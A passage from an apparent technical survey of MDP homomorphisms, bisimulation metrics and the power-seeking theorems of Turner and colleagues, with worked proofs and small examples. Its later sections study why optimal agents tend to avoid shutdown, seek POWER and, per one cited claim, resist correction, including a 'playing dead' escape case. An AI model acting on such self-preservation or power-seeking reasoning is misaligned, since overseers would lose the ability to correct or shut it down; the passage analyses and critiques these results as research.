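&+ \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[V^{\star}(s') - \bar V^{\star}(f(s'))\big] \\
&+ \gamma \sum_{\bar s} \big[P(\bar s \mid s,a) - \bar P(\bar s \mid f(s), g_s(a))\big]\, \bar V^{\star}(\bar s)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first part is at most $\varepsilon_r$. The second is at most $\gamma\Delta$, because it averages errors that are themselves no larger than $\Delta$. For the third, let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the smaller MDP. Its values then differ by at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $\varepsilon_p$ of the probability changes the average by at most $\varepsilon_p R/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the parts and solving for $\Delta$ gives

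$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_r + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_p R}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Ravindran and Barto used a bound of the same form, with an extra factor of 2, on the difference between an optimal policy's value in the reduced MDP and the value of its lifted version. The bound goes back to Whitt (1978).

With rewards between 0 and 1, so that $R = 1$, the bound grows quickly as the agent becomes more patient:

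| $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Bound if only rewards differ, by 0.01 | Bound if only transitions differ, by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward mismatch of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. For example, if a terminal state gives a reward of 0.99 per step instead of 1, its value falls from 100 to 99, an error of only one per cent.

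Errors in the transitions are more serious because they can change where the agent spends the rest of its time. Suppose a state in the approximate model gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but in the true environment the agent has a probability of 0.01 at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the value drops from 100 to $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 50.3$. The bound of 99 overstates this loss, but it is nearly exact when the probability of falling is smaller. At a probability of 0.0001, the value drops by 0.98 and the bound is 0.99.

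With average reward, no such guarantee is possible in general. Any leak, however small, cuts the long-run average from 1 to 0, because the agent eventually falls in. Exact homomorphisms preserve the best average reward, but nearly exact ones can fail completely to do so.

The error from an approximate map is limited when a task has a fixed number of steps $H$. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) derives an episodic version of the bound for such tasks, in which transition errors compound over the remaining steps and contribute a factor of $H^2$. For continuous-time control, *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the error grows in proportion to the mismatch and increases as discounting weakens.

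The same reasoning covers approximate symmetries. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* constructs a symmetric MDP by averaging the real MDP's rewards and transitions over the group, then measures how much the real ones differ from these averages. The bound above applies with these differences as $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$. Mirrored state-action pairs have equal values in the averaged MDP, so their values in the real one differ by at most $2\Delta$. Differences in rewards or transitions at only a few states, such as those next to an obstacle, can still affect the value of every state from which the agent can reach them.

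### Measuring how alike two states are

The bound uses the worst mismatch anywhere in the environment, and it counts all displaced probability as equally harmful. Ferns and colleagues developed bisimulation metrics, which are more discriminating. A bisimulation metric assigns a distance to every pair of states, and the distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. In a version scaled to the units of value, it satisfies

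$$d(s,u) = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(u,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid u,a)\big) \Big)$$

$W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance. To turn one distribution into the other, we move probability between states and multiply each amount moved from state $x$ to state $y$ by $d(x,y)$. $W_d$ is the smallest possible sum of these products. The definition refers to itself, but a computer can find the distances by setting them all to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle.

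Suppose R1 pays 1 and R2 pays 0.99, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Their distance is $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$. Now take two states with equal rewards, one leading to R1 and the other to R2. The total variation distance between their next states is 1, the largest possible, because they never lead to the same place. Their bisimulation distance is only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which is also the exact difference in their values. In general the metric bounds this difference:

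$$|V^{\star}(s) - V^{\star}(u)| \le d(s,u)$$

This holds because $V^{\star}$ obeys a recursion of the same form. The optimal values of two states can differ only through their rewards and the values of the states that follow, and $d$ accounts for both.

Like the five types above, this metric compares actions with the same name. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, removed the restriction. They first measure the distance between two state-action pairs:

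$$\delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) = |r(s,a) - r(u,b)| + \gamma\, W_{d_{\mathrm{lax}}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid u,b)\big)$$

Each action in one state then gets its closest counterpart in the other, and the worst of these matches sets the distance between the states:

$$d_{\mathrm{lax}}(s,u) = \max\Big\{ \max_a \min_b \delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big),\;\; \max_b \min_a \delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) \Big\}$$

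This lax distance is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states. In Ravindran's four-state MDP, s2 and s3 have an ordinary distance of at least 0.6, because action a1 earns 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. Their lax distance is 0, since a1 in s2 matches a2 in s3. Taylor and colleagues proved that the lax distance still bounds the difference in value and is never larger than the ordinary one:

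$$|V^{\star}(s) - V^{\star}(u)| \le d_{\mathrm{lax}}(s,u) \le d(s,u)$$

They tested the lax and ordinary metrics on a cross-shaped world with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. An agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8. No two of the 25 cells are bisimilar, because the action that leads towards the centre has a different name in each arm. As the tolerance for merging increased, the lax metric soon reduced the world to six or seven groups, close to the natural grouping of cells by distance from the centre. The ordinary metric tends to merge neighbouring cells first, although these can behave quite differently.

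Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, measure distances between states of two different MDPs. The metric can compare an MDP with a reduced version in which each state takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative state. If every state lies within $\sigma$ of its representative, the optimal values change by at most $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, half the previous bound. The metric also bounds the loss when a policy that is optimal in a simulator is used in the real world. If each real state lies within $d$ of its simulated counterpart, the loss is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, that is 2, where the highest possible value is 10. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states, the new bounds always held, and those for merging states were much tighter than the old ones. Tao and colleagues say the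 main gap in their theory is the average-reward case, because most of their bounds become infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

An agent that is still learning has a further source of error. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, bounds the total by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big)$$

where the learning error measures how far the agent is from having solved the reduced problem, and the abstraction error uses the lax way of matching actions. Rosas concludes that an agent should begin with a coarse map and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since further practice on the same map brings little.

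### What a lifted policy can lose

Accurate values do not guarantee equally good behaviour, because an agent that relies on slightly wrong values may repeat a small mistake at every step. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied this problem, and Abel's thesis gives the proofs. Suppose states merge whenever their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. Abel's argument has three steps:

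1. The values in the reduced MDP are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones.
2. If the agent takes the action that looks best in the reduced MDP once and acts optimally afterwards, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
3. If it follows the reduced MDP's policy for ever, it can lose this much again at every step, for a total of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the three limits are 0.1, 0.2 and 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the highest possible value is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they are 1, 2 and 200. The limit of 200 is useless because no policy can lose more than 100.

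Merging states with similar rewards and transitions gives a better guarantee than merging states with similar optimal action values. The derivation of $\Delta$ works for any fixed policy as well as for the optimal one, so the reduced MDP's estimates of the optimal value and the lifted policy's value are each off by at most $\Delta$. The lifted policy therefore loses at most $2\Delta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward mismatch of 0.01 leads to a loss of at most 2, compared with at most 200 for an equal mismatch in optimal action values. The first published bound of this type was too loose by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and Abel credits Taïga and colleagues with finding a mistake in the proof and tightening the result.

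Actual losses can be far smaller than these limits. In Abel's experiments on Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value. In randomly generated MDPs with 100 states, exact merging removed no states because no two had identical optimal action values. As approximate merging removed more states, value fell gradually.

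### When the best action is certain

A prediction about behaviour needs the right action, and small errors in value matter only if they change the order of the actions. Suppose the reduced MDP ranks action $a$ first in some state and its estimates are off by at most $\Delta$. For any other action $b$, the worst case is that $a$ is really worth $\Delta$ less than its estimate and $b$ is worth $\Delta$ more. So $a$ is certain to be the best action in the original MDP if

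$$\bar Q^{\star}(f(s), g_s(a)) - \bar Q^{\star}(f(s), g_s(b)) > 2\Delta \quad \text{for every other action } b$$

To guarantee that an approximate map predicts the best action in a state, the action gap (the difference in value between the best and second-best actions) must exceed twice the value error $\Delta$. A map may therefore determine the best action in some states but not in others. Where the condition fails, the predicted action may be wrong, but taking it once and acting optimally afterwards loses at most $2\Delta$.

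In the fork, let the rewards be 1 at R1, 1.01 at R2 and 0.8 at L, with $\gamma = 0.9$. R1 and R2 are nearly symmetric, and merging them into a state R with reward 1.005 gives $\Delta = 0.005/(1-0.9) = 0.05$. In the reduced MDP, going right from start has a value of about 8.14 and going left has a value of 7.2. The gap of 0.94 is well above $2\Delta = 0.1$, so the agent certainly goes right.

The reduced MDP merges the two actions at J, so the approximate symmetry does not determine the choice there. An optimal agent always goes right, because R2 gives slightly more reward. The two actions are worth 9 and 9.09, a difference within the permitted 0.1. An approximate symmetry can limit how much the values of two actions it exchanges differ, but it cannot predict which of them an optimal agent will choose.

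The condition is harder to meet when the agent is more patient. Suppose a model of the fork gives L, R1 and R2 a reward of 1 each, and the true rewards may differ from these by up to 0.01. The model predicts that the agent goes left, because L is one step closer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, left is worth 9 and right is worth 8.1, so the gap of 0.9 exceeds $2\Delta = 0.2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they are worth 99 and 98.01, so the gap is 0.99, but $2\Delta$ has grown to 2. If the true reward is 0.99 at L and 1.01 at R1, left is worth 98.01 and right is worth 98.99, so the optimal agent takes the longer route.

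## How do permutation arguments reach conclusions about most reward functions?

A homomorphism predicts behaviour for one reward function at a time. Turner and colleagues ask which action is optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have in a given environment, and they answer by comparing the options each action leaves open. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns the options after action A into some of the options after action B. Swapping the rewards of the same pairs then turns every reward function that favours A into one that favours B, so at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

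### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe an option by its visit distribution, the discounted number of times a policy visits each state from a given start:

$$f^{\pi,s}(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = x \mid \pi,\ \text{start in } s)$$

In the fork at $\gamma = 0.9$, there are three visit distributions from start:

| Choices | start | L | J | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
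| left | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, then left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. To get the value of a policy, we multiply each entry by the reward of its state and add the results:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_x f^{\pi,s}(x)\, r(x) = f^{\pi,s} \cdot r$$

Let $\mathcal{F}(s)$ be the set of visit distributions that deterministic policies can produce from $s$. The dynamics determine this set, and the reward function $r$ weights each entry of a distribution. The optimal value of $s$ is the maximum of $f \cdot r$ over all $f \in \mathcal{F}(s)$.

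Some visit distributions never matter. The paper's main example shows why. It has eight states, renamed here, and every transition is certain:

| State | The agent can move to |
|---|---|
| start | O, H or K |
| O | O only |
| H | A1 or A2 |
| A1 | A1 or A2 |
| A2 | A1 only |
| K | B1 or B2 |
| B1 | B1 or B2 |
| B2 | B1 or B2 |

Going up from start leads to the terminal state O, going left to H, and going right to K. A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is strictly better than all others from the same state for at least one reward function and discount rate. For an agent in B1, alternating forever between B1 and B2 is dominated because it is never better than settling in whichever of the two has the higher reward. Alternating between A1 and A2 is non-dominated because the agent cannot stay in A2 and may have no better way to collect a high reward there.

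### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging the optimal value of a state over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, V^{\star}_r(s,\gamma) - r(s) \,\big]$$

The formula subtracts $r(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot control that reward. The factor in front turns the remaining total into a reward per step, so POWER stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

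Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in O gets whatever O pays, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in B1 can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. A1 lies between them:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(\mathrm{O}) = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{POWER}(\mathrm{A1}) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\Big(\tfrac23 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{POWER}(\mathrm{B1}) = \tfrac23$$

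At $\gamma = 0.9$, A1 has a POWER of about 0.59. This is lower than B1's because an agent that prefers A2 can occupy it only every other step. In the fork, L has a POWER of 1/2 and J has 2/3, for the same reasons as O and B1 respectively.

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. The definition sets no minimum amount. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that could permanently disempower humanity.

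If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. For a patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, large losses of POWER therefore come from moves that are hard to undo. The definition of POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. Some policy would have a person buy a winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that person has the power to win the lottery, because they can't find that policy. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses only the policies the agent can find.

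POWER also depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the reward function that gives 1 to O and 0 to everything else, O has the highest possible POWER and B1 has none. A general claim that B1 offers more power therefore has to cover many reward functions or distributions.

### What "most" means

The count runs over the orbit of a reward function $r$ under all state permutations. Let $v_A(r)$ and $v_B(r)$ be the best values available from two sets of options, $A$ and $B$. Most reward functions favour $B$ if, for every $r$,

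$$\#\{r' \in \mathrm{Orbit}(r) : v_B(r') > v_A(r')\} \;\ge\; \#\{r' \in \mathrm{Orbit}(r) : v_A(r') > v_B(r')\}$$

The inequality has to hold in every orbit separately, so it holds for any choice of initial rewards. It also allows equality. "Most" therefore means that $B$ is at least as good as $A$ for at least half of each orbit, counting ties.

The same definition works for distributions of reward functions, where a permutation changes which state gets which distribution of rewards. If all the states' rewards are independent draws from one distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so its orbit has a single member. The inequality then holds for that distribution itself, as in the uniform example.

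Comparisons of this kind do not always combine. Most distributions give A1 at least as much POWER as O, and most give B1 at least as much as A1. But these may not be the same distributions, so it does not follow that most distributions rank all three states in this order.

The definition also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although a designer is more likely to specify some of them than others.

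### Why the poorer action cannot win the count

Let $\phi$ be a state permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original. The set $B$ contains a copy of the set $A$ if $\phi$ maps every member of $A$ to a member of $B$. In the paper's example, exchanging H with K, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 turns everything the agent can do after going left into something it can do after going right.

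Let $\phi f$ and $\phi r$ be the visit distribution and the reward function after the exchange. If both change together, every number of visits still meets the same reward, so the value stays the same:

$$(\phi f) \cdot (\phi r) = f \cdot r$$

Now take the best option in $A$ for the reward function $r$. Its copy is in $B$ and has the same value under $\phi r$. $B$ may contain something even better, so

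$$v_A(r) \le v_B(\phi r)$$

This holds for every reward function, including $\phi r$. Since $\phi(\phi r) = r$, it follows that

$$v_A(\phi r) \le v_B(r)$$

Suppose that $r$ favours the poorer set, so that $v_A(r) > v_B(r)$. Putting the inequalities together gives

$$v_A(\phi r) \;\le\; v_B(r) \;<\; v_A(r) \;\le\; v_B(\phi r)$$

So $\phi r$ favours $B$, the richer set. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, and $\phi r$ belongs to the same orbit as $r$. Each member of the orbit that favours $A$ therefore has its own partner that favours $B$, so at least as many members favour $B$ as favour $A$. The argument also works if $B$ contains copies of only the non-dominated members of $A$, because the dominated ones never raise the maximum.

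This proof permutes only the rewards, so $\phi$ does not have to be a transition automorphism. Exchanging H with K and A2 with B2 does not preserve the example's dynamics, because an agent can stay in B2 but not in A2.

If the agent has options besides $A$ and $B$, exchanging rewards may also change the value of a third option, which could then become better than both. The theorems about optimal actions rule this out by requiring that the exchange leave the other relevant options unchanged.

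### Results for every discount rate

Turner and colleagues apply the argument first to POWER and then to actions. By Proposition 6.6, if $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of the non-dominated part of $\mathcal{F}(s')$, then state $s$ has at least as much POWER as state $s'$ for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The proposition applies to B1 and A1, with B1 as $s$ and A1 as $s'$.

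Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state $s$. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with action $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with $a'$. There are two conclusions, each with its own condition:

- Action $a$ tends to seek at least as much POWER as $a'$, provided that the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$.
- Action $a$ tends to be optimal at least as often as $a'$, provided that the only way from $s$ to any state reachable after either action is to take $a$, $a'$ or an action with identical effects.

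Both propositions hold at every discount rate. In each, the richer side has a strict majority in some orbits if it also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy and the discount rate is strictly between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, settling in B2 is such an option and the other conditions hold, so going right tends to be optimal over going left.

The required similarity is hard to satisfy because a visit distribution includes every state on the agent's path. In the fork at $\gamma = 0.9$, going left gives the entries 1 and 9, while going right and then left gives 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Swapping states cannot turn one list into the other, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply.

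Its conclusion can also be false in the fork. Comparing the rows of the table shows that going left is strictly better if

$$r(\mathrm{L}) > 0.1\, r(\mathrm{J}) + 0.9 \max\{r(\mathrm{R1}), r(\mathrm{R2})\}$$

There are 20 ways to assign a reward of 1 to three of the five states, 0.95 to another and 0 to the last. Left is strictly better in 9 of them, right is strictly better in 7, and the two tie in 4. Right offers more terminal states, but the shorter route to L and the reward at J also affect the count.

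An extra state W on the way to L removes the problem. If left leads to W and then to L, the two journeys have the same length:

| Choices | start | W | L | J | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, then left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Swapping W with J and L with R1 turns the first row into the second. The action Right then tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

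### Results for average reward

Average reward ignores the journey, so Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with long-run outcomes, which they call recurrent state distributions:

$$d^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\, f^{\pi,s}$$

Each entry is the share of time that the policy spends in a state. The original fork has three long-run outcomes from start: spending all of the time in L, in R1 or in R2. Exchanging L and R1 turns the first outcome into the second, and the different lengths of the routes no longer matter.

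Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes available from the same state, $D$ and $D'$. It has two conditions:

1. $D$ contains a copy of $D'$.
2. The outcomes in $D$ and $D'$ share no states with any other non-dominated long-run outcome.

Then, for most reward functions, $D$ does at least as well as $D'$ at providing an outcome with the best average reward. The second condition keeps the exchange of rewards from affecting the other options. If $D$ also has a non-dominated outcome outside the copy, $D$ has a strict majority in some orbits.

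The five states of the fork make it possible to count a whole orbit. Take five distinct rewards, which can be arranged in 120 ways. The rewards at start and J do not affect the average, and there are $5 \times 4 = 20$ ways to choose them. The other three rewards can then go to L, R1 and R2 in six orders. L has the highest of the three in two of these orders, and R1 or R2 has it in four:

$$\text{left optimal: } 20 \times 2 = 40 \qquad\qquad \text{right optimal: } 20 \times 4 = 80$$

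This two-to-one majority holds for any five distinct rewards. It depends on swaps such as L with R1, which a count restricted to transition automorphisms would exclude. The rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, which favoured left by 9 to 7 under discounting, favour right by 8 to 2 under average reward, with 10 ties.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states. Suppose there are at least two states in which the agent can be certain to settle permanently. For most reward functions, the other outcomes do at least as well as settling in any given one of these states. If there are at least three such states, the majority is strict in some orbits.

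The corollary concerns only where agents end up. A robot that could idle for ever in the centre of a room tends not to, but it may well cross it. A terminal state is different because an agent that enters it can never leave. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that policies with the best average reward tend to avoid shutdown if the agent could settle elsewhere.

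The video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, illustrates this. The example keeps the game's rules but allows any reward function in place of the usual score. Running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, survival is therefore at least as good as immediate death.

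Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that a highly intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with human ones. Turner and colleagues are more careful in the original paper, where they say the theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, because learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent.

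### How large the majority is

The proof with a single exchange guarantees the conclusion for only half of each orbit, even if the richer action leaves open a thousand times as many outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result by using several exchanges at once. It also extends the approach beyond optimal agents to decision procedures that can be redirected by permuting their parameters.

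The fork shows how several exchanges help. Exchanging the rewards of L and R1 turns the 40 arrangements that favour left into 40 in which R1 has the highest reward of the three terminal states. Exchanging L and R2 gives 40 others in which R2 has it. These two groups do not overlap, so right must win at least twice as many arrangements as left. In general, if $D$ contains $n$ separate copies of $D'$, and the outcomes in both sets share no states with other non-dominated outcomes, then $D$ wins at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit. Counting ties, it is optimal for at least this share of the orbit:

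$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

In the paper's example, the agent can settle forever in O, A1, B1 or B2. Turner and Tadepalli's Corollary D.12 treats settling in A1, B1 and B2 as three copies of settling in O. Avoiding O is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. The true share can be larger. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, avoiding O is strictly better when the reward is on A1, A2, B1 or B2, and worse only when it is on O. The other three placements are ties, so avoiding O is optimal for seven of the eight.

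Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. Figures like this depend on how many distinct final states the model includes.

The bound depends only on the number of whole copies. Suppose an agent must choose between a group of two terminal states and a group of three, and all five states have distinct rewards. The group of three contains only one whole copy of the group of two, so the theorem guarantees that the agent prefers the larger group under at least half of the permutations of the rewards. Direct counting gives three-fifths, because each state has the highest reward in an equal share of the permutations. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a similar ratio holds for more complicated outcomes.

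### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment in which an agent can go north or north-east. Going north lets the agent reach both of the long-run outcomes available from the north-east, plus a third. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ approaching 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the state to the north-east. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3. Going north is optimal only if the extra outcome is the best of the three, because it is a longer route to the other two.

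A critic gave a similar example in a forum discussion of the paper, with five states in a row. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next, and the fifth represents shutdown. Moving on from the first state gives up an option and so reduces POWER. But under average reward, moving on is optimal unless the first state has the highest reward, so it is optimal for 96 of the 120 orderings of five distinct rewards.

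Theorem 6.13 does not apply to this choice because the outcomes overlap: the agent can reach the last four states whether or not it waits. The conclusion about shutdown still holds, since the agent ends up in the fifth state for only 24 of the 120 orders. An optimal agent may take several steps towards shutdown and then stop before reaching it.

This conflict cannot arise when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action whose set contains the copy then tends to be both optimal for average reward and more POWER-seeking. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be common in environments with irreversible actions.

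### Does a little randomness break the argument?

The same forum discussions raised a more serious objection, which is that a copy has to match every probability exactly. Suppose one action causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, and no consequence of the other action has that probability. Then no exchange of states can turn the outcomes of the first action into outcomes of the second. The critic concluded that the theorems almost never apply in environments with randomness.

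Pac-Man illustrates the problem. When ghosts can kill the player, they move predictably, so the paper's claim about the game stands. If at least one ghost always moved at random, a surviving player could not be certain of reaching any particular final state, because the final screen shows where the ghosts are. Immediate death would still lead to a single state with certainty, and no outcome of survival would be a copy of it.

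Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also notes that power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces.

Turner replied in the forum that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. Turner sketched a reason for the case where every state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In that case, a small change in the visit distributions should cause only a small change in the probability that an action is optimal.

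A slippery version of the fork makes it possible to test this reply. Each action at J now leads to the intended terminal state with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to the other one with probability $\varepsilon$. The agent can still reach L with certainty, but not R1 or R2, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies. Let $t$ be the larger and $b$ the smaller of the rewards at R1 and R2. For small $\varepsilon$, going right is worth $(1-\varepsilon)t + \varepsilon b$ on average. With independent uniform rewards, $t$ has a mean of 2/3 and $b$ has a mean of 1/3, so

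$$\Pr(\text{right optimal}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac23 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac13 = \tfrac23 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

A slip of one per cent lowers the probability from 0.667 to 0.663, just as Turner expected.

The reasoning extends to environments where randomness moves at most a share $\delta$ of the time in each long-run outcome to other states. With rewards between 0 and 1, this changes the value of each outcome by at most $\delta$. Which of two actions is better can therefore change only if their values were within $2\delta$ of each other. Turner and colleagues prove that, under any continuous distribution of rewards, two different outcomes tie with probability zero. So if the actions have no outcomes in common, the probability of such a near-tie goes to zero as $\delta$ does.

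However, the original theorems make a stronger claim, about every orbit, and this claim can fail after a very small change. Take the slippery fork with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards of 1, 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0. The outcome depends mainly on where the 0 goes:

| State with reward 0 | Left optimal | Right optimal |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 24 |
| R1 or R2 | 48 | 0 |
| start or J | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

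If the 0 is on R1 or R2, the one-per-cent risk of landing there outweighs the tiny differences between the other rewards. Without slipping, right would win this orbit by 80 to 40. For any positive $\varepsilon$, some rewards are close enough together to produce the same result. Turner's reply is therefore correct for a fixed, continuous distribution of rewards and a small enough change, but the claim that the richer action does at least as well in every orbit is still false.

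Nearly symmetric transition probabilities don't guarantee nearly symmetric long-run outcomes, because small changes in the probabilities can completely change those outcomes. If R1 and R2 each had a tiny probability per step of moving to L, every policy would eventually end in L, and left and right would have the same average reward.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines the related question of whether an agent that has a known reward function and goes willingly to a safe shutdown state still does so after a small change in its environment. Using a bisimulation metric, it finds that this behaviour survives in some cases and fails in others. In the "playing dead" case, the changed environment contains a state that is almost indistinguishable from shutdown under the metric, except that the agent can escape from it.

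## What can be proven if only symmetries of the dynamics are allowed?

The power-seeking theorems exchange the rewards of states that have different roles in the environment, such as L and R1 in the fork. If we can permute rewards only by transition automorphisms, most of what we can still prove is equalities. Actions that a symmetry exchanges are optimal equally often. When no symmetry exchanges two actions, the symmetries alone do not determine which is optimal more often. This is always the case when one action offers everything the other does and more.

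Four results make this precise. The first is a known fact about relabelled MDPs, and the other three follow from it by short arguments worked out here.

### Relabelling the rewards relabels the optimal policies

Let $g$ be a transition automorphism. It turns a reward function $r$ into $gr$ and a policy $\pi$ into $g\pi$ by moving every entry to its new label:

$$(gr)(gs) = r(s), \qquad\qquad (g\pi)(ga \mid gs) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

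As in the fork, the reward depends only on the state. Values move with the labels:

$$V^{g\pi}_{gr}(gs) = V^{\pi}_{r}(s)$$

To see why, take any path $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ that an agent might follow under $\pi$. Its probability is a product of terms $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The relabelled path has the same probability under $g\pi$, because $g$ preserves both kinds of term, and it collects the same rewards in the same order. Every policy is also the relabelled version of some policy. So if a policy did better than $g\pi$ under $gr$, undoing the relabelling would give one that did better than $\pi$ under $r$. Writing $\Pi^{\star}(r)$ for the set of optimal policies, we get result 1:

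$$\Pi^{\star}(gr) = g\,\Pi^{\star}(r)$$

The optimal policies for the transformed reward function are the transformed optimal policies. The proof never uses the discount rate, so it covers average reward as well. Applied to the value of taking one action first and acting optimally afterwards, the same reasoning gives

$$Q^{\star}_{gr}(gs, ga) = Q^{\star}_{r}(s,a)$$

Two MDPs are isomorphic if they are identical except for the labels of their states and actions. Ravindran observes that a policy learned for one also works for the other once the labels are translated. An environment with reward function $r$ is isomorphic to the same environment with reward function $gr$.

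The fork shows that under other permutations, the optimal choice need not change with the rewards. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the reward per step be 1 at R1, 0.95 at L and 0 at every other state. Going left is worth $9 \times 0.95 = 8.55$ and going right is worth 8.1, so left is optimal. If we swap the rewards of L and R1, going left is worth 9. Left remains optimal because L is one step closer than R1, and relabelling the actions cannot compensate for that.

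### Exchangeable actions win equally often

Suppose that $g$ fixes a state $s$ and swaps two actions $a$ and $b$ there. Let $G be any group of permutations that contains $g$. Result 2 is that, in every orbit of reward functions under $G$, as many make $a$ strictly better than $b$ as make $b$ strictly better than $a$.

For the proof, apply the equation for action values to any member $r'$ of the orbit:

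$$Q^{\star}_{gr'}(s,b) = Q^{\star}_{r'}(s,a), \qquad\qquad Q^{\star}_{gr'}(s,a) = Q^{\star}_{r'}(s,b)$$

If $r'$ favours $a$, then $gr'$ favours $b$ by the same margin, and vice versa. Since $gr'$ is in the same orbit as $r'$, and $g$ maps different reward functions to different reward functions, the orbit contains as many reward functions that favour $a$ as favour $b$. Any others favour neither.

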